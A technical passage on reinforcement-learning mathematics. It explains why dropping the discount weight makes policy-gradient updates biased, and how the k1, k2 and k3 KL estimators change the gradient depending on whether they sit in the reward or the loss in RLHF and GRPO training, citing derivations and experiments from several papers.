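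The discount factor enters this formula in two places. Inside $Q_\gamma$, it discounts rewards back to the step at which the agent acts. The outer $\gamma^t$ discounts the result back to the start of the episode, so states visited later get less weight. Most implementations keep the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ but drop the outer weight:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}Q_\gamma(S_t,A_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\Big].$$

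Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight, including PPO, use this unweighted update. Only one of the eight original papers points out that the update is biased, and three make false claims about it.

The usual explanation for dropping the weight is that keeping it wastes data. With $\gamma=0.99$, a sample from step 500 would have less than a hundredth of the influence of a sample from step 0. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) suggests this as the likely motive. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) notes that practitioners also usually judge an agent by its undiscounted return, in which late steps matter as much as early ones.

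### Thomas's analysis of the bias

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2012) showed that the missing discount weight biased two popular algorithms that their developers had presented as following the exact gradient. Actor-critic methods, such as PPO, train a second model to predict future rewards, and the "natural" versions follow the natural gradient.

In his example, the state starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step until it reaches 1. The reward is $-(a-s)^2$, so the ideal action equals the current state. But the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with the same mean $\theta$ in every state, so $\theta$ cannot match them all. The best $\theta$ is the average of the states visited, with the state at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. This is about 0.5 for $\gamma=1$, 0.45 for $\gamma=0.995$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=0.5$. Algorithms with the correct weight found the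 optimum for each $\gamma$, but the biased ones stayed near 0.5 throughout.

In this example, actions don't affect which states come next, so the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ doesn't change how the actions compare. Without the outer weight, the update is therefore the gradient of the undiscounted return, up to the natural gradient's rescaling.

Thomas also asked whether the biased algorithms have a different objective in general. For tasks that never end, he proved that they follow the natural gradient of the average reward per step if

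$$\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla\bar d(s)=0,$$

where $\bar d(s)$ is the long-run fraction of time spent in state $s$. This holds if the policy has no influence on which states the agent visits, but few interesting tasks are like that. Whether the update has some other objective in the remaining cases stayed open until the proof by Nota and Thomas.

### Why the update has no objective

Their proof starts by rewriting the unweighted update as

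$$G=\sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s),\qquad d(s)=\Pr(S_0=s)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(S_t=s).$$

To check this, note that $\nabla V_\gamma(s)$ is the correct discounted gradient for an episode that starts in $s$, so it gives weight $\gamma^k$ to the choice made $k$ steps later. Adding up the contributions from all starting points, the choice at step $i$ gets a total weight of

$$\gamma^i+(1-\gamma)\big(\gamma^{i-1}+\dots+\gamma+1\big)=\gamma^i+(1-\gamma^i)=1,$$

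as it should in an update without the outer weight.

The same sum works for rewards. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, uses this to write the undiscounted return as $J_1=\sum_s d(s)V_\gamma(s)$. The product rule then shows exactly what is missing from $G$:

$$\nabla J_1=\underbrace{\sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s)}_{G}+\underbrace{\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla d(s)}_{\text{missing}}.$$

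The unweighted update treats the distribution of visited states as fixed, although the policy affects it. KL penalties computed token by token can omit a similar dependence.

This also makes the update fail the symmetry test. The derivative of $G_j$ with respect to $\theta_i$ contains the term $\sum_s\frac{\partial d(s)}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial V_\gamma(s)}{\partial\theta_j}$, which generally changes when $i$ and $j$ swap places. Nota and Thomas confirm the asymmetry in a task with two choices and a separate parameter for each. Let $p(\theta_1)$ be the probability that the agent moves from the first state to the second, and $u(\theta_2)$ the probability that it then takes the only action with a reward, which is 1. The first choice has a discounted value of $\gamma u$ if the agent moves on, and the agent reaches the second choice with probability $p$. So

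$$G=(\gamma\,p'u,\;p\,u'),\qquad \frac{\partial G_1}{\partial\theta_2}=\gamma\,p'u',\qquad \frac{\partial G_2}{\partial\theta_1}=p'u'.$$

These cross-derivatives are equal only if $\gamma=1$. For any smaller $\gamma$, the unweighted update is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any function.

The result shows that the update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective, but the update isn't harmful in this task. The correct gradient of $J_\gamma$ is $(\gamma p'u,\,\gamma pu')$, and $G$ differs from it only by a factor of $1/\gamma$ in the second entry. This factor is positive for $\gamma>0$, so training still ends with the agent moving to the second state and collecting the reward.

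### Settling on the worst policy

As a minimal standard, Nota and Thomas propose that the update should not end at a policy that is the worst possible under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. In their first example, the agent takes a reward of 1 now and misses a reward of 2 later. This policy is the worst for the undiscounted return but the best for the discounted return, so the example shows the ordinary short-sightedness that discounting causes.

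Their second example fails the standard. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of action $a_1$ in every state, and $\gamma=0$, so $Q_\gamma$ counts only the immediate reward. In the first state $a_1$ earns 1, and an agent that always chooses $a_1$ eventually earns 100. The trouble comes from a second state, where $a_2$ has a larger immediate advantage than $a_1$ had in the first. A simplified version with three states, and a reward of 2 for $a_2$ in the second, shows the mechanism:

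| State | Reached | Reward for $a_1$ | Reward for $a_2$ | Contribution to $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | 1 | 0 | $+p(1-p)$ |
| Second | Always | 0, then on to the third state | 2, then the episode ends | $-2p(1-p)$ |
| Third | After $a_1$ in the second | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each state contributes the probability of reaching it, times $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, times the amount by which $a_1$'s immediate reward exceeds $a_2$'s. The third state contributes nothing because both actions earn 100 there. The total is $G=-p(1-p)$, which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training drives $p$ to 0 and the agent always chooses $a_2$.

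With $\gamma=0$ the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so $J_0=p$. The undiscounted return is

$$J_1=p+2(1-p)+100p=2+99p.$$

Both objectives are lowest at $p=0$, where the agent ends with a discounted return of 0 when it could have had 1, and an undiscounted return of 2 when it could have had 101. The correct update for the discounted objective is $+p(1-p)$, because the weight $\gamma^t$ removes everything after the first step. The correct update for the undiscounted objective is $+99p(1-p)$, which is $100p(1-p)$ more than $G$. The missing term accounts for this difference. Choosing $a_1$ more often makes the agent reach the third state more often, and $G$ leaves out that effect.

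No one would train with $\gamma=0$, but Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist for $\gamma=0.99$ or higher if the episodes are long enough. In the three-state version, it is enough to add waiting. Let the second choice come at step 100 and the reward of 100 at step 600, with nothing happening in between. At $\gamma=0.99$ the three updates, as multiples of $p(1-p)$, are then:

- unweighted: $1-2+100\gamma^{500}=-0.34$
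- discounted: $1-2\gamma^{100}+100\gamma^{600}=+0.51$
- undiscounted: $1-2+100=+99$

Training again ends at the worst policy for both objectives.

This failure occurs because the same parameter controls several states, so a strong preference in one state can override the others. It can happen even when $G$ has a potential, since in the three-state version $G$ is the gradient of $-p$. Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing, though it looks artificial with a single parameter, is routine when the agent can't tell some states apart or when a neural network represents the policy.

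### Raising the discount factor during training

Since the missing term contains the factor $1-\gamma$, its size is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. Nota therefore treats the unweighted update as a biased gradient of the undiscounted return, and removes the bias gradually. He proves that the gradient of $J_1$ converges to zero if the step sizes $\alpha_i$ add up to infinity, their squares have a finite sum, and

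$$1-\gamma_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{c}$$

for some positive constant $c$. If the step size falls tenfold, for instance, $\gamma$ could go from 0.99 to 0.999. In the 600-step example the unweighted update changes sign once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.991, and from then on it pushes towards the better policy.

The proof covers exact expected updates, not noisy sampled ones. It also requires a bound on the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, and Nota acknowledges that standard neural networks rarely satisfy it. A fixed $\gamma$ close to 1 does not guarantee a small error, because the constant in front of $1-\gamma$ grows with the number of states and the length of the episode. In the 600-step example, $1-\gamma$ is only 0.01, yet the error is slightly larger than the gradient.

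### Separate parameters for each state

The missing weight matters much less if every state has its own parameters. The unweighted update then multiplies each state's part of the discounted gradient by a positive number, which is the expected number of visits to that state divided by the expected discounted number of visits. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this setting, if an episode can start in any state, the exact expected update reaches the highest possible discounted return at any constant step size.

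They also work out which update is faster in the long run. If each state has a single best action and the policy is a softmax, the shortfall from the best return eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. The unweighted update's shortfall, divided by that of the exact update (normalised to make the step sizes comparable), tends to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_s\frac{d_\gamma(s)}{d_1(s)},$$

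where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $d_\gamma$ and $d_1$ are the fractions of visits to each state under the optimal policy, with and without discounting. For example, if there are two states and discounting raises the first one's share from 60% to 90%, the ratio is $(1.5+0.25)/2=0.875$, so the biased update ends up ahead. In other tasks the ratio exceeds 1 and the exact update wins.

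For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker result. Under smoothness conditions, the squared length of the normalised exact gradient repeatedly falls to roughly $(1-\gamma)^2$ times a constant, or below. But a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. In the three-state example, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is zero at both the worst policy and the best.

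### Measurements and corrections

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the weight $\gamma^t$ on 12 tasks, which combined two simulated robots with several discount factors. They scored both versions by discounted return, the objective that the restored weight is supposed to help optimize. Ordinary PPO still scored higher on 8 of the 12 tasks.

They attribute this to representation learning, because late samples help the network learn useful features even if they hardly affect the discounted return. To test this, they trained a policy with the correct weight and used the late samples only to train a second output of the same network. This did better than the corrected version in all 8 tasks, although the improvement was not clear for one robot at the lower discount factors. It roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of the tasks.

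In a second experiment, they reversed the sign of the reward after the step at which $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05 (step 59 if $\gamma=0.95$). The behaviour the agent learned late in the episode was now wrong for the early part, which determined nearly all of the discounted return. Ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. So the unweighted update does well when early and late states require similar behaviour, and badly when they require conflicting behaviour, as in the counterexample.

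The neural-network experiments by Wang and colleagues, on two small grid worlds and a swinging-arm task, are consistent with this. The biased and corrected runs generally became more alike as $\gamma$ approached 1. At smaller values of $\gamma$, the biased update sometimes learned faster, though in some settings the corrected one improved faster at first.

Restoring $\gamma^t$ is the simplest correction. Thomas describes an equivalent one, which ends each episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and trains without discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$ this leaves at most 100 steps per episode on average, which can discard most of the data. Wang and colleagues describe two later methods that avoid weights that shrink so quickly, but require learning another quantity. Che and others (2023) train a network to predict a correction for each state, while Tosatto and others (2022) estimate the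 gradient of the value function directly.

### The discount factor in language-model training

At $\gamma=1$ the weight $\gamma^t$ is 1 at every step, so leaving it out changes nothing. GRPO always effectively uses $\gamma=1$, because it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. PPO has $\gamma$ as a setting, and any value below 1 brings the error back. When the score arrives only at the last token, there is also a more basic reason to choose $\gamma=1$, which is that at $\gamma=0.99$ a token 500 places earlier would get credit for only 0.7% of the score.

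## The log-ratio penalty: correct in the reward, without effect in the loss

A language-model recipe with $\gamma=1$ avoids the discounting error, but its KL penalty can still have the wrong gradient. The simplest case is the log-ratio estimate k1. Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly the gradient of the intended penalty, but putting it in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero for any $\beta$.

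### k1 in the reward

For k1, the path-wise part of the penalty's gradient is the average of $\nabla\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference does not depend on $\theta$, so this is just the average of the score function, which is zero:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{0}+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[k_1(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Training with k1 in the reward computes the remaining term, so the gradient is complete. In the two-answer problem, training with small steps therefore ends at the intended probability, which is 0.649 for $q=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$.

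*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) checks the case in which the baseline is the average over a group of $N$ answers that includes the answer being scored. Including that answer scales the expected gradient of the penalty and the gradient of the reward by the same factor, $(N-1)/N$, so the balance between the two stays the same.

### k1 in the loss

If k1 is in the loss instead, the software differentiates it and the sampled penalty step is $-\beta\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this expression does not contain the reference policy. Replacing the reference with any other model would therefore leave every training step unchanged.

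The penalty's step averages to zero, so the expected update is the reward gradient alone. In the two-answer problem, this gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the probability of the good answer goes to 1 for every $\beta$. At the intended probability of 0.649, where the update should be zero, it is 0.228.

Combining the penalty step with the reward step makes its effect clearer:

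$$r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)-\beta\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\big(r(y)-\beta\big)\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

This is ordinary policy-gradient training with $\beta$ as a baseline. If the recipe has no other baseline, the extra term can reduce the noise. At $p=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, both answers give a step of 0.25, so there is no noise.

Most recipes already subtract a good baseline, so subtracting a further constant makes the steps noisier. Take $p=0.5$ again, with a baseline of 0.5 and $\beta=1$. Each answer gives a step of 0.25 without the penalty, but with it the good answer gives $-0.25$ and the bad one $+0.75$. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.5, and a sampled good answer becomes less likely. More generally, if rewards are 0 or 1 and $\beta=1$, no advantage exceeds $\beta$, so no sampled answer is reinforced. Training still improves the policy on average,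 because it pushes wrong answers down harder than right ones.

The expected gradient of a k1 loss is exactly zero only if every answer has the same weight. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's sum over tokens by the answer's length $|y|$. The expected gradient is then $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[1/|y|]$, which still doesn't depend on the reference policy, and descending it favours longer answers.

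### k2 in the loss

The squared log-ratio k2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, yet it works in the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla k_2(y)=\nabla\,\frac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=k_1(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

For every sample, the gradient of k2 in the loss equals the term that k1 contributes in the reward. If the samples come from the current policy, both therefore give the exact gradient of the reverse KL in expectation. Tang and Munos derived the correct gradient of k2 in June 2025, before Liu and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof of the equivalence in October.

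Liu and colleagues compare the two placements by converting penalties in the loss into equivalent penalties in the reward. If a penalty in the loss depends on the policy only through $\log\pi(y)$, placing its derivative with respect to $\log\pi(y)$ in the reward gives the same on-policy gradient. For k1 this derivative is the constant 1, and for k2 it is k1.

The conversion also gives a short proof that k2 is the only loss with the correct gradient, which Tang and Munos only suggest. Suppose the loss is a smooth function $\psi$ of the log-ratio. In the two-answer problem, let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the log-ratios of the good and bad answers. The expected gradient is $p(1-p)[\psi'(t_1)-\psi'(t_2)]$, and the correct one is $p(1-p)[t_1-t_2]$. Some choice of $p$ and $q$ produces any pair of log-ratios with opposite signs, so if the two gradients agree for all $p$ and $q$, then $\psi'(t)-t$ has the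 same value at every positive and every negative $t$. So $\psi(t)=t^2/2+ct+d$ for constants $c$ and $d$. This is k2 plus a multiple of k1, which only adds noise, and a constant, which has no effect.

The two correct versions can still behave differently in practice. If the algorithm divides rewards by their spread, as GRPO does, it also rescales a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss, so the same $\beta$ gives penalties of different strengths. The versions are equivalent for whole answers, but not if the software squares each token's log-ratio separately, or if the samples come from another policy and have no importance weights. According to Liu and colleagues, the OpenRLHF library uses k2 in the loss, as does the long-run training recipe ProRL.

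### A good estimate can be a bad loss

The usual reason for choosing an estimate is how well it measures the divergence. That has little bearing on its gradient, as the two-answer problem shows at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, where the true KL is 0.223 and its true gradient is 0.347:

| Estimate | Average value | Expected gradient in the reward | Expected gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.223 | 0.347 | 0 |
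| k2 | 0.265 | 0.077 | 0.347 |

When k1 is used in the loss, its average is correct but its gradient is useless. The average of k2 is wrong, but automatic differentiation omits part of that average's gradient, and the two errors cancel. The full gradient would be $0.347+0.077=0.424$, which is too large, and the omitted term is the 0.077 excess.

Using k2 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives the good answer probability 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.2. The penalty should raise the policy's probability, but k2 is 0.240 for the good answer and 0.007 for the bad one, so training lowers the good answer's probability further.

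Tang and Munos measured the errors of KL estimates and gradient estimates for a policy that chooses among 100 options. With few samples, k2 estimated the KL more accurately than k1, but with many samples its bias dominated. The error of the correct gradient estimate kept falling as the number of samples grew, while the error of the gradient obtained by differentiating k1 levelled off at a high value.

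They then trained policies with these gradients. When the only goal was to bring the policy closer to a distant reference, k1 in the loss moved it further away over time, which they attribute to random drift. When they added a reward and started from the reference, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the intended optimum, and closer still with more samples per step. Using k1 in the loss produced no such improvement.

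### Language models trained on fresh samples

The same prediction holds in language models. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared its reward with its distance from the reference. With k1 in the loss, the model moved furthest for a given reward, regardless of $\beta$.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 mathematics prompts. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, used each batch for a single update, and set $\beta=0.5$ for every penalty. The scores below are averages over several mathematics tests and several general reasoning tests.

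| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

The runs with k1 in the loss ended close to those with no penalty, although their general scores were two to three points lower. The k2 runs improved much less, as one would expect if a strong penalty was holding the policy near its starting point. With k2, setting $\beta=0.5$ limits improvement on these tests, but that doesn't make k2 a bad implementation.

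For the smaller model, the training curves with k1 in the loss were almost the same as those with no penalty. For the larger model, they separated late in the run, when the k1 policy suddenly moved further from the reference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the k1 term, but they do not report measurements of gradient noise.

The most detailed comparison comes from Shah and colleagues in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The reference was the starting model. For each problem they sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. They used a "leave-one-out" baseline, subtracting the mean reward of the other four answers from each answer's reward. The batch size was 256 and the learning rate $10^{-6}$, and every update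 used fresh samples. They ran each configuration at $\beta=0.05$, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and compared k1 in the loss with a run at $\beta=0$. They tracked accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems.

With k1 in the reward, training was stable, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy. With k1 in the loss, the results varied:

| Model | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 1 |
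| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.3 and 1 |

The Qwen row follows the paper's text. The caption of the corresponding plot instead names 0.1 and 1 as the unstable values.

The derivation predicts that k1 in the loss should keep the policy no closer to the reference than no penalty would, and that a run which stays stable should resemble one at $\beta=0$, as the stable Qwen runs did. The derivation does not predict that any run will become unstable, since a zero-mean term may be too small to matter. Shah and colleagues offer the added variance as "a potential explanation" for the instability, but this remains a conjecture.

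Some of the evidence fits the noise explanation. The noise grows in proportion to $\beta$, and Qwen failed at the two largest values of $\beta$. Llama, however, was stable at 0.1 and unstable at 0.05, where the noise is half as large. Chance differences between runs could explain that, but so could a cause other than noise.

The paper's only direct measurement of gradient variance is weak evidence about the early part of a language-model run. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance, but the measurement used a two-parameter model of binary sequences that was not at its reference. Fine-tuning starts at the reference, where the log-ratio of every answer is zero. At that point, k1 in the reward adds no noise, while k1 in the loss multiplies every score function by the full $\beta$.

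They also trained Qwen with k1 in both the reward and the loss, using $\beta=0.1$ for 150 steps. The loss term adds the same noise to a correct penalty, and the model performed about as well as with k1 in the reward alone. So at $\beta=0.1$ the noise was tolerable, at least alongside a working penalty. A sharper test would drop the reference model and subtract $\beta$ from every advantage. With the same averaging over tokens, this gives the same update as k1 in the loss, so any instability could not be due to the KL penalty as such.

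### Several updates from one batch

Sampling answers is slow, so many recipes make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy $\mu$ instead of the current $\pi$. If the software differentiates k1 without importance weights, the expected gradient is now

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi),$$

which is generally not zero. Descending the k1 loss therefore increases $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$, so it pushes the policy away from the one that produced the samples. The reason is that every such step makes the sampled answers less likely. With fresh samples this cancels on average, because an answer that has become less likely also turns up less often. Samples from $\mu$ keep turning up at the old rate.

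This extra push is zero at $\mu$, but $\mu$ is an unstable rest point. For a small displacement $\delta$ from $\mu$'s parameters, the push is approximately $\beta F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It continues whatever movement the policy has already made, much as momentum would, even if that movement was a random error.

In the two-answer problem, let $m$ be the probability of the good answer under $\mu$. The push is $\beta(p-m)$, and the reward, with correct importance weights, adds $p(1-p)$. For $m=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the total is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.293. If noise took $p$ that low, further updates with samples from $\mu$ would drive the good answer's probability towards zero, despite its higher reward. A few updates rarely change $p$ that much, and each new batch replaces $\mu$ with the latest policy. But the clipping in PPO and GRPO does not prevent this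 failure, because it limits only the reward term.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with batches of 1,024 split into four updates of 256. Training remained stable with k1 in the reward, but with k1 in the loss, it was less stable on samples from an older policy than on fresh ones. The outward push explains why older samples made training less stable, but its size depends on how far the policy moves between the first and fourth updates. The paper does not report that distance, so noise may also have caused part of the instability.

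## GRPO's KL penalty: the gradient of a different divergence

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. On fresh samples of whole answers, differentiating k3 gives exactly the gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, although the stated objective contains the reverse KL. Training is then ordinary gradient ascent on a reasonable objective, but the optimum is a different policy. (GRPO computes k3 at every token, which adds a further error. Here a whole answer counts as one choice.)

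### Differentiating k3

The estimate k3 is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1+\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The constant has no gradient, and the gradient of the log-ratio is $\nabla\log\pi$ because the reference is fixed. For the remaining term, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)^2}\nabla\pi(y)=-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

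Now average over answers from the policy. The log-ratio contributes nothing, as with k1 in the loss. In the other term, the policy's probability cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

The last step holds because $\log\pi$ is the only part of the forward KL that depends on $\theta$. Tang and Munos give the same derivation. (Their appendix has a stray minus sign in one intermediate line, but the result is right.)

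In the two-answer problem, the gradient of the forward KL is simply $p-q$, so the expected update is

$$G(\theta)=p(1-p)-\beta(p-q).$$

At $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, the penalty's gradient is 0.3, close to the correct 0.347. At $p=0.999$ it is 0.799, but the correct gradient is 0.008. As $p$ approaches 1 and the policy becomes deterministic, the correct penalty's gradient shrinks toward zero along with the reward's gradient, while the forward KL's gradient approaches its maximum.

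The whole penalty comes from the term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$, which Schulman added to k1 only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant $c$ gives

$$\hat k_c=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+c\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right).$$

For every $c$, the average of this estimate is the reverse KL. Its expected gradient in the loss, however, is $c\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, so $c$ works as a second penalty coefficient. With $q=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, four equally unbiased estimates lead to four different policies:

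| $c$ | Final probability of the good answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (k1) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 |
| 1 (k3) | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.447 |

A negative $c$ would push the policy away from the reference. Tuning $c$ to get a less noisy estimate would unintentionally change the strength of the penalty. For example, setting $c=1.155$ when $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$ removes the noise entirely but makes the penalty 15.5% stronger. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularising effect of k3 "completely incidental".

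### The new optimum

The expected update is the gradient of

$$J_F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

In the terms of the hidden-objective construction, each answer has the weight $r(y)+\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. This decreases as the answer becomes more probable, so there is only one optimum, and all the weights are equal there. Writing $\lambda^*$ for their common value and solving for $\pi$ gives

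$$\pi_F(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)}.$$

The number $\lambda^*$ must be larger than the highest reward and must make the probabilities sum to one. Only one value does both, and a binary search finds it. Multiplying both sides by $\lambda^*-r(y)$ and summing over answers shows what it is: $\beta$ plus the average reward $\bar r$ of the policy $\pi_F$. The optimum can therefore also be written

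$$\frac{\pi_F(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{\beta}{\beta-(r(y)-\bar r)}.$$

The intended optimum $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward, while $\pi_F$ multiplies it by this fraction. (Vojnovic and Yun find the same form for GRPO itself, with rescaled rewards.)

With two answers the condition becomes $p^2-(1-\beta)p-\beta q=0$, so

$$p_F=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}.$$

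| $q$ | $\beta$ | Intended probability | Probability with k3 in the loss | Intended factor on the odds | Factor with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 7.39 | 7.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 | 22,026 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.510 | 7.39 | 103 |

The error is negligible in the first row. In the second row, k3 leaves the policy too close to the reference, and in the third, much too far from it.

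### When the error is small, and which way it goes

If the differences in reward are small compared with $\beta$, both optima multiply the reference probability by about $1+(r-\bar r)/\beta$ and differ only at second order. With $q=0.2$ and $\beta=5$, for example, the intended probability is 0.234 and k3 gives 0.236. The two divergences are almost equal near the reference, so penalising either one gives nearly the same policy.

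The close match in the first row of the table is a coincidence. The intended factor on the odds depends only on $\beta$, whereas the factor with k3 falls as the good answer becomes more common. At $\beta=0.5$, the two factors are equal when $q$ is about 0.21. k3 makes the good answer too likely below that value and too unlikely above it. At $q=0.5$, for example, it gives the good answer a probability of 0.809 instead of 0.881.

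The forward KL hardly penalises raising the probability of an answer that the reference almost never gives, because it averages over the reference's samples. At $q=0.01$, raising the good answer's probability to 0.5 gives a forward KL of 0.64 and a reverse KL of 1.61. As $q$ approaches zero, the good answer's probability under the intended penalty also approaches zero, but with k3 it approaches $1-\beta$ for $\beta<1$. This could be a serious weakness when the reward comes from a learned model. If the highest-scoring answer exploits an error in the reward model, and the reference almost never produces that answer, the forward KL offers much less protection than the intended penalty.

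The forward KL heavily penalizes dropping answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\pi_F$ gives every answer at least $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of its reference probability, which is 3.8% for $\beta=0.04$, the value in the original GRPO experiments. With this $\beta$ and $q=0.2$, the wrong answer would appear about once in 32 samples under $\pi_F$, but about once in 18 billion under the intended optimum.

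### A pull that depends on rare samples

These results describe the average update, and a small batch can be far from the average. Suppose again that $q=0.2$ and the policy has reached $p=0.999$. The gradient of k3 is 0.0008 on a good answer and 798 on a bad one, so almost all of the pull towards the reference comes from the one sample in a thousand that is bad. A group of 64 answers contains no bad answer 94% of the time, and when one does appear, gradient clipping would remove most of its effect. A real run could therefore go past the forward-KL optimum and stay past it for a long time.

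Long answers make this worse, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 256 tokens is 5% more likely under the reference than under the policy, the whole answer is about 266,000 times more likely. Computing k3 token by token avoids ratios this large.

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) tested k3 on whole answers. They trained diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens in no fixed order, so there is no simple probability for each token given the ones before it. On Sudoku puzzles, the reward stagnated at a low level with k3 in the loss. With k1 it rose, fluctuated violently and then fell to zero, while k2 gave steady learning and the highest reward. Ou and colleagues blame the exponential in k3. But their models can only approximate the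 probability of an answer, and the exponential also magnifies errors in that approximation, so ordinary language models might have less trouble with k3.

### Experiments with the forward-KL penalty

Tang and Munos confirmed the predicted optimum in their problem with 100 options. They gave each option a random reward and used 4 samples per step by default. With k3 in the loss, using more samples per step did not bring the final policy much closer to $\pi^*$, and the remaining distance levelled off. The final policy's distance from $\pi_F$ fell more smoothly. In a separate test without a reward, k3 brought a distant policy closer to the reference, because both divergences are zero at the reference, but it did so more slowly than the correct gradient.

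In their Llama runs on MATH, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference, both at $\beta=0.001$ and at other values of $\beta$. They suggest that the policies stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal, and that longer training might separate them.

That seems right, and it limits what the experiment can show about the end of training. At $\beta=0.001$, the intended optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. A policy still close to the reference is far from that optimum, so the runs compare the updates early in training, not the policies they would converge to.

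In a third experiment, which started far from the reference, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with no reward. When they computed both penalties token by token, the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the reverse KL, but k3 made little progress.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k3 in the loss with k1 in the reward on two models, using the MATH set-up described earlier. Training with k3 was stable, which fits the derivation, since the gradient of the forward KL pulls the policy back towards a well-defined optimum. But after 250 steps, the models trained with k1 in the reward scored higher. At $\beta=0.05$, their average advantage, relative to the scores with k3, was:

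| Model | Two mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
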